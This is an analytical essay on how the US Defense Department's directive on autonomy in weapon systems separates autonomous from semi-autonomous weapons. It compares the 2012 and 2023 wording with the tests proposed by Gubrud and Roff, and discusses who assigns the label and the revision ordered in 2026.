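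He found a gap in how a human may specify the target. A human could do so by name, type, location, physical description, allegiance or behaviour, and all of these are compatible with "a human has decided". If a human only has to nominate the target, he wrote, then even the Terminator of the films might qualify as semi-autonomous. Scharre and Horowitz could accept this without contradicting themselves, since their definition covers only who chose the victim, not how dangerous the machine is. It is more awkward for the directive, because the label determines how closely senior officials review a weapon.

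His real example was Lockheed Martin's Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, then due to enter service in 2018. In a company video, the missile steers around unexpected threats, searches for an enemy fleet, identifies the one ship it will attack and plans its approach, all without contact with a person. Markoff got confirmation that the Pentagon classed it as semi-autonomous. Gubrud pointed out in The New Atlantis (2015) that it therefore needed no senior review. Roff had also picked out this missile, noting that it was unclear who chose among several ships, or how. The comparison with the Wren doesn't help much here. A missile that can scan a wide area can be launched before its crew has found a ship, so the label has to rest on what the crew did.

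Gubrud's other objection applies even when an officer has chosen one particular ship, because the missile still has to recognise it. The radar and infrared signals it receives vary with the angle, the weather and the enemy's countermeasures. Its computer compares them with a database and scores the match. Designers can set a high threshold for attack, but if they required certainty, the missile would never hit anything. Gubrud argued that when the missile has to tell an enemy cruiser from a cruise liner, it is making a lethal decision under uncertainty.

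Scharre and Horowitz avoid the word "decision" for anything a weapon does, to stay clear of questions about machine intelligence and free will, but this choice of vocabulary does not remove the threshold. A pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range also relies on radar returns and may be wrong, as Gubrud allows when he says that humans and robots alike see only shadows. I think Gubrud shows that recognising a target can go as badly wrong as choosing one, but not that they are the same act. The difference is clearest when the human has named one ship. It begins to disappear when the human has given only a description, because the missile then attacks whatever it recognises as a match.

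As a remedy, Gubrud proposed a test he called "autonomy without mystery", which counts anything that acts without further human intervention as autonomous. He classed weapons that need only a final "Go" from a person as "nearly autonomous" and wanted controls on them too, since engineers could easily remove the need for the signal. An accountable operator would have to act deliberately at each decision to proceed, and an encrypted record would let others verify afterwards that the operator had done so.

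Gubrud would call everything that acts alone autonomous, which, as Scharre and Horowitz had warned, makes many existing missiles autonomous weapons. He accepted this, but replied that the concern was about the future, not the past, and that a treaty could list the classes of weapon it did not ban. Landmines and missiles that fly to fixed coordinates could be left to other treaties. Automated defences against incoming munitions could stay, with human supervision and limits on range. He wanted an outright ban on "hunter-killer" weapons such as the anti-ship missile. Roff, by contrast, proposed in 2016 to ban only weapons that learn and change their sub-goals while deployed.

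The list of exceptions brings back much of the difficulty Gubrud wanted to avoid. Its drafters must describe an ordinary homing missile in words that do not also cover the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, and the obvious way is to ask whether a person picked out the target first. Gubrud's own proposals come close to this test. He would never permit an autonomous system to seek "generic target classes", which requires some way to tell a class of targets from a particular target.

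## How specific a human's choice must be, and who assigns the label

The Department of Defense also had to distinguish a class of targets from a particular target, and it did so in the January 2023 version of the directive. The new glossary defines a specific target group as "a discrete group of potential targets", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. The definition excludes a general class of targets and a type of target, "such as a particular model of tank or aircraft".

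This settles some of the cases that Roff raised. Someone who launches a Harpy against hostile radars has named only a class, so the Harpy is autonomous, as Scharre and Allen had already concluded from the older wording. Someone who picks photographs of tanks for a training set has at most described a type of target, so that choice cannot make a weapon semi-autonomous. When the Department of Defense announced the new text, an official speaking on background called it "a clarification, not a major change". This suggests that the department thought the old wording already excluded such readings, although the old glossary gave no indication of this.

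The officer who sends a missile to destroy the enemy's tanks in a valley remains a hard case. If a drone has filmed twelve tanks there and the officer means those twelve, they are a discrete group. If nobody has looked, the officer has chosen only a type of target and an area. The department does not say whether limiting a type of target to an area makes it a group. Each of its examples of a group begins with the word "particular", which suggests that it doesn't and that somebody must know of these tanks before the launch. The definition also sets no limit on the size of the group or the age of the sighting.

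### From "determination" to "identification"

The department also changed its definition of target selection. In 2012 the term meant the "determination" that a target is to be engaged, and since 2023 it has meant the "identification" of a target "for engagement". The directive gives no reason for the change, so its effect is a matter of interpretation. Determining that a ship is to be attacked is a decision a commander can make in a briefing room without seeing the ship. Identifying a ship is closer to what a computer does when it matches a radar return to a stored profile.

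Both editions let a semi-autonomous weapon identify "potential targets" by itself. The division of tasks between machine and operator now depends on the difference between identifying a potential target and identifying a target for engagement. Suppose a missile in flight matches a ship to its stored image and dives on it. Under the 2012 wording, one could say that the missile selected nothing, because an officer had already determined that this ship was to be attacked. Under the 2023 wording, it is natural to say that the missile identified the ship for engagement, as nearly every homing missile does. Such missiles still count as semi-autonomous mainly because of the separate clause on fire-and-forget munitions, which the department kept almost word for word.

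Roff's question, "Is it 'detect' or 'select'?", is therefore still open, and the new wording may have made it harder to answer. The requirement that a semi-autonomous weapon leave the operator in control of "the decision to select" targets supports the older sense, since the department evidently still regards selecting as a decision. The department kept the word "control" here but, as Human Rights Watch noticed, removed it from several other passages.

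The revision does little to answer Roff's question about the operator. It now defines an unintended engagement as an attack on something that "commanders or operators" did not mean to target, whereas the Department of Defense's 2012 definition mentioned only operators. But the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, on the same page, still refers only to targets that "an operator" has selected.

### One missile, four orders

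Suppose a warship launches an anti-ship missile that nobody can contact afterwards. The missile recognises ships with software that does not change in flight. The table classifies it by what the crew ordered it to attack. Under Roff's 2016 test, a weapon is automatic unless it learns or changes its sub-goals while deployed, whereas Gubrud counts anything that acts without further human intervention as autonomous.

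| Target of the order | 2012 text | 2023 text | Roff's 2016 test | Gubrud's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One named ship | Semi-autonomous | Semi-autonomous | Automatic | Autonomous |
| A particular flotilla | Semi-autonomous | Semi-autonomous | Probably automatic | Autonomous |
| Any ship of a given class in an area | Unclear, probably autonomous | Autonomous | Automatic | Autonomous |
| Whatever a trained classifier labels hostile | Unclear, probably autonomous | Autonomous | Unclear, probably automatic | Autonomous |

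The semi-autonomous entries assume the crew follows procedures that should keep other ships out of the seeker's view. The 2012 entries for a class of ship and for a classifier are unclear because the department had not yet defined "specific target group."

The doubts about Roff's test have a different cause. A missile that picks one ship out of a flotilla chooses among a range of objects, which she treated as a mark of real selection, but it does not learn. People set the classifier's criteria only in the sense that they chose its training examples. "Hostile" is also a judgement about allegiance or behaviour, unlike the radar signatures she had in mind. If the classifier kept learning in flight, her ban would cover the missile whatever the crew had ordered.

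Only the directive's classification changes as the order becomes vaguer. Roff's test depends on whether the software learns and Gubrud's on whether a person intervenes after launch, so how much the crew knew when it fired doesn't affect either result. (Gubrud ruled out vague orders separately.) The directive's line should be more useful than Roff's to anyone worried about missiles that search for something to destroy. Under the 2023 text, a navy that intended its missile for either of the two vaguest orders would have to submit it for senior review, because none of the exemptions covers an offensive weapon of that kind.

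### The formation that scatters

An order that is specific at launch can lose its specificity before the weapon arrives. In a July 2026 article for Just Security, Noah Tan imagined a brigade sending a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance had spotted 20 minutes earlier. The order fits the 2023 definition almost exactly, but by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have split up to find cover.

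Tan was unsure whether the swarm should then search for the individual tanks, even inside the area the brigade had assigned to it. Such a search would arguably break the link between the attack and the human judgement behind it. If the drones then violated the laws of war, it would be unclear whether the commander who approved the original target was responsible.

The answer depends on whether the brigade selected twelve individual tanks or a formation. If it selected a formation, that selection ended when the formation broke up. If it selected individual tanks, the drones are still pursuing selected targets wherever those tanks drive, but the drones would need some way to tell them from others of the same model. Otherwise, the swarm would attack any tank of that model it found in the area, and the 2023 definition expressly excludes a model of tank as a target group.

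The 2023 edition of the directive also requires weapons of both classes to keep an attack within the intended geographic area and time, and otherwise to break off or get further input from an operator. If the brigade had confined its attack to the area where the tanks were first seen, the drones would have to stop at the edge of that area. The rule is less useful if the commander wanted the tanks destroyed wherever they went.

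The case also supports Scharre and Horowitz's argument from flight times, since a target has little time to change in the few minutes a HARM is in the air. Tan's tanks have had at least 20 minutes, enough to travel ten kilometres at a modest 30 kilometres an hour. As the delay grows, the commander's choice of particular tanks becomes little more than a description for the drones to match.

### Who decides which class a weapon belongs to

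Roff also argued that militaries would only need to claim that a weapon is semi-autonomous. The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile comes closest to a test of this argument, because the Pentagon classed it as semi-autonomous even though Lockheed Martin's video appeared to show it choosing its own target.

The label may still have been correct. If the navy launches the missile only at a ship or flotilla that somebody has already found, the missile is semi-autonomous under both editions of the directive. If crews may order it to sink any destroyer in some stretch of sea, it is autonomous, at least under the 2023 text. The video cannot show which class applies, because the class depends on what the crew chose beforehand and the video shows only what the missile does. The case therefore does not prove that the Pentagon merely asserted the label, but it shows that outsiders have difficulty checking such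 labels.

The 2023 rules now require senior review of a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, unless an exemption covers it. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons extends only to those "without any modes of operation" in which they are meant to work autonomously. For the anti-ship missile, it would therefore matter whether the software has a setting for attacking any ship of a given class. Officials with access to the software can check for such a setting more easily than they can establish what a crew intended.

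The department dropped the 2012 safeguard on lost communications, but the rule on modes also replaces most of it. A drone designed today to choose new targets after losing contact has an autonomous mode, so it would ordinarily need review.

Intention still matters because the exemption depends on how a mode is "intended to function". The department also added a flow chart to help officials decide whether a weapon needs a review, and it exempts a weapon that is "only intended to be used as a semi-autonomous weapon system". A drone might be able to attack by itself but belong to a unit that always requires an operator's approval. The rule on modes suggests that this drone needs a review, but the flow chart could exempt it because of the unit's procedures.

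Tan's example of such a weapon is the Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril. It can recognise and track targets and coordinate with other drones in a swarm. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene, which would make it a supervised autonomous weapon. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator must make the final decision on each attack, which would make it semi-autonomous. Tan warned that contractors often describe their products in whatever terms win contracts.

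Within the department, the armed services are the first to decide how to label a weapon. They must submit any weapon that requires approval, so a weapon they consider semi-autonomous may never reach the reviewers. The label matters slightly more than it used to, because the approval rule formally covered both classes in 2012, but the 2023 version applies only to autonomous weapons.

The department added a requirement that its acquisition rules make officials document any determination that a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding. The directive does not specify who makes or checks this determination. The new requirement would not have covered the original anti-ship missile, which was due to enter service in 2018.

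A new Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group could provide a check. Its members come from the department's policy, acquisition, research, testing, legal and AI offices and from the Joint Staff. The group supports the senior reviewers and guides weapons developers through the rules, but it advises the services on whether a particular weapon needs review only "when requested". The directive gives it no power to call in a weapon that a service has chosen not to mention. Horowitz, who was then at the Pentagon, told reporters that the new directive "doesn't change the approval requirements", as Breaking Defense reported, but it did add an exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

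A service has one good reason not to use the label dishonestly. Combatant commanders, who lead American forces in the field, must use each weapon in line with its approval as autonomous or semi-autonomous. If a navy called a hunting missile semi-autonomous to avoid the review, commanders could not use it to hunt unless they obtained the approval the navy had tried to avoid. This restriction discourages dishonest labeling, provided that somebody enforces it.

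### What outsiders can see

Human Rights Watch asked for clarity about which person or agency decides whether a weapon needs review. At a briefing for campaign groups on 30 January 2023, an unnamed defence official would not say whether any weapon had ever been reviewed, but said the department was "constantly having conversations about weapon systems" to see how they fall under the directive. A Pentagon spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) also declined to discuss particular weapons.

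Such conversations may work well, but they leave the public unable to tell whether the department applies the label strictly or generously. The Pentagon said in 2019 that no weapon had yet had to undergo the review, which is consistent with either.

Human Rights Watch also criticised the 2023 directive for weakening some of the language on testing. The 2012 directive required measures to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, whereas the 2023 version requires "sufficient confidence" that they will. The change matters especially for semi-autonomous weapons, because they depend on the ordinary tests and get no senior review afterwards.

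Its other main complaint was that the department had kept the waiver for urgent military need. The new waiver is in some ways broader. Any one of the senior officials may now request it from the Deputy Secretary, and it explicitly covers the paragraph that requires their approval, so Scharre is now clearly right to read it as a way around the whole process. The waiver clause also no longer makes an exception for legal reviews, although another paragraph still requires the services to conduct them.

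Congress has since required the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver, giving the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. A weapon that the department has classed as semi-autonomous needs no waiver, so this law would not require the Secretary to notify Congress about it.

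The labels have begun to matter outside the department too. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes coercive measures that the Pentagon took against the AI company Anthropic in February and March 2026, after the company rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. If a contract excludes such weapons and relies on the Pentagon's definitions, a broad reading of "semi-autonomous" means the exclusion covers fewer weapons.

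### The update ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered a new version of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense, 90 days to issue it. The memorandum also requires an annual review to keep up with changes in AI. Under the department's rules, the 2023 text could have remained in effect for up to ten years.

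The memorandum does not mention the two classes, the senior review or the meaning of target selection. Its general policy could support either looser or stricter rules. Agencies must eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but they must also ensure that AI systems are controllable, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Operators can do little to correct a missile they cannot contact after launch, whichever class it belongs to.

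Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week later to ask how the department would limit the risks of a hurried revision. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm. He feared that an adversary might cause such accidents by manipulating weapons the United States had fielded too quickly.

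Others saw the update as a chance to improve the definitions. Tan wanted the Pentagon to explain how tightly bound a specific target group must be, to settle cases like that of the scattered tanks. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argued that the revision would matter only if the definition of an autonomous weapon also covered the software that chooses targets and directs other weapons.

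Bondar and Mande have found a real gap in the definitions. Suppose a program picks a target and sends a missile to its coordinates without human approval. The missile on its own is not autonomous, because it selects nothing, but it is not semi-autonomous either, because no operator has selected the target. The department could close the gap by treating the program and the missile as a single weapon system, much as Roff did with the combat aircraft in her 2024 essay. Bondar and Mande would write this into the definition. They also want the United States to begin experimenting with autonomy at once, so they are not trying to restrain these weapons.

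The 90 days ended on 3 September. A search of public sources in early December 2026 found no revised directive and no report of a missed deadline, so it is unclear whether the department has issued the revision.

The body that assigns the label may change. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities", and that its planners want it to begin operating by October 2027. The 2023 directive already makes Special Operations Command, like the services, responsible for submitting its own weapons for review. If the new command gets the same role, an organisation whose mission is to build uncrewed weapons quickly will often be the first to decide whether a drone is autonomous or semi-autonomous.
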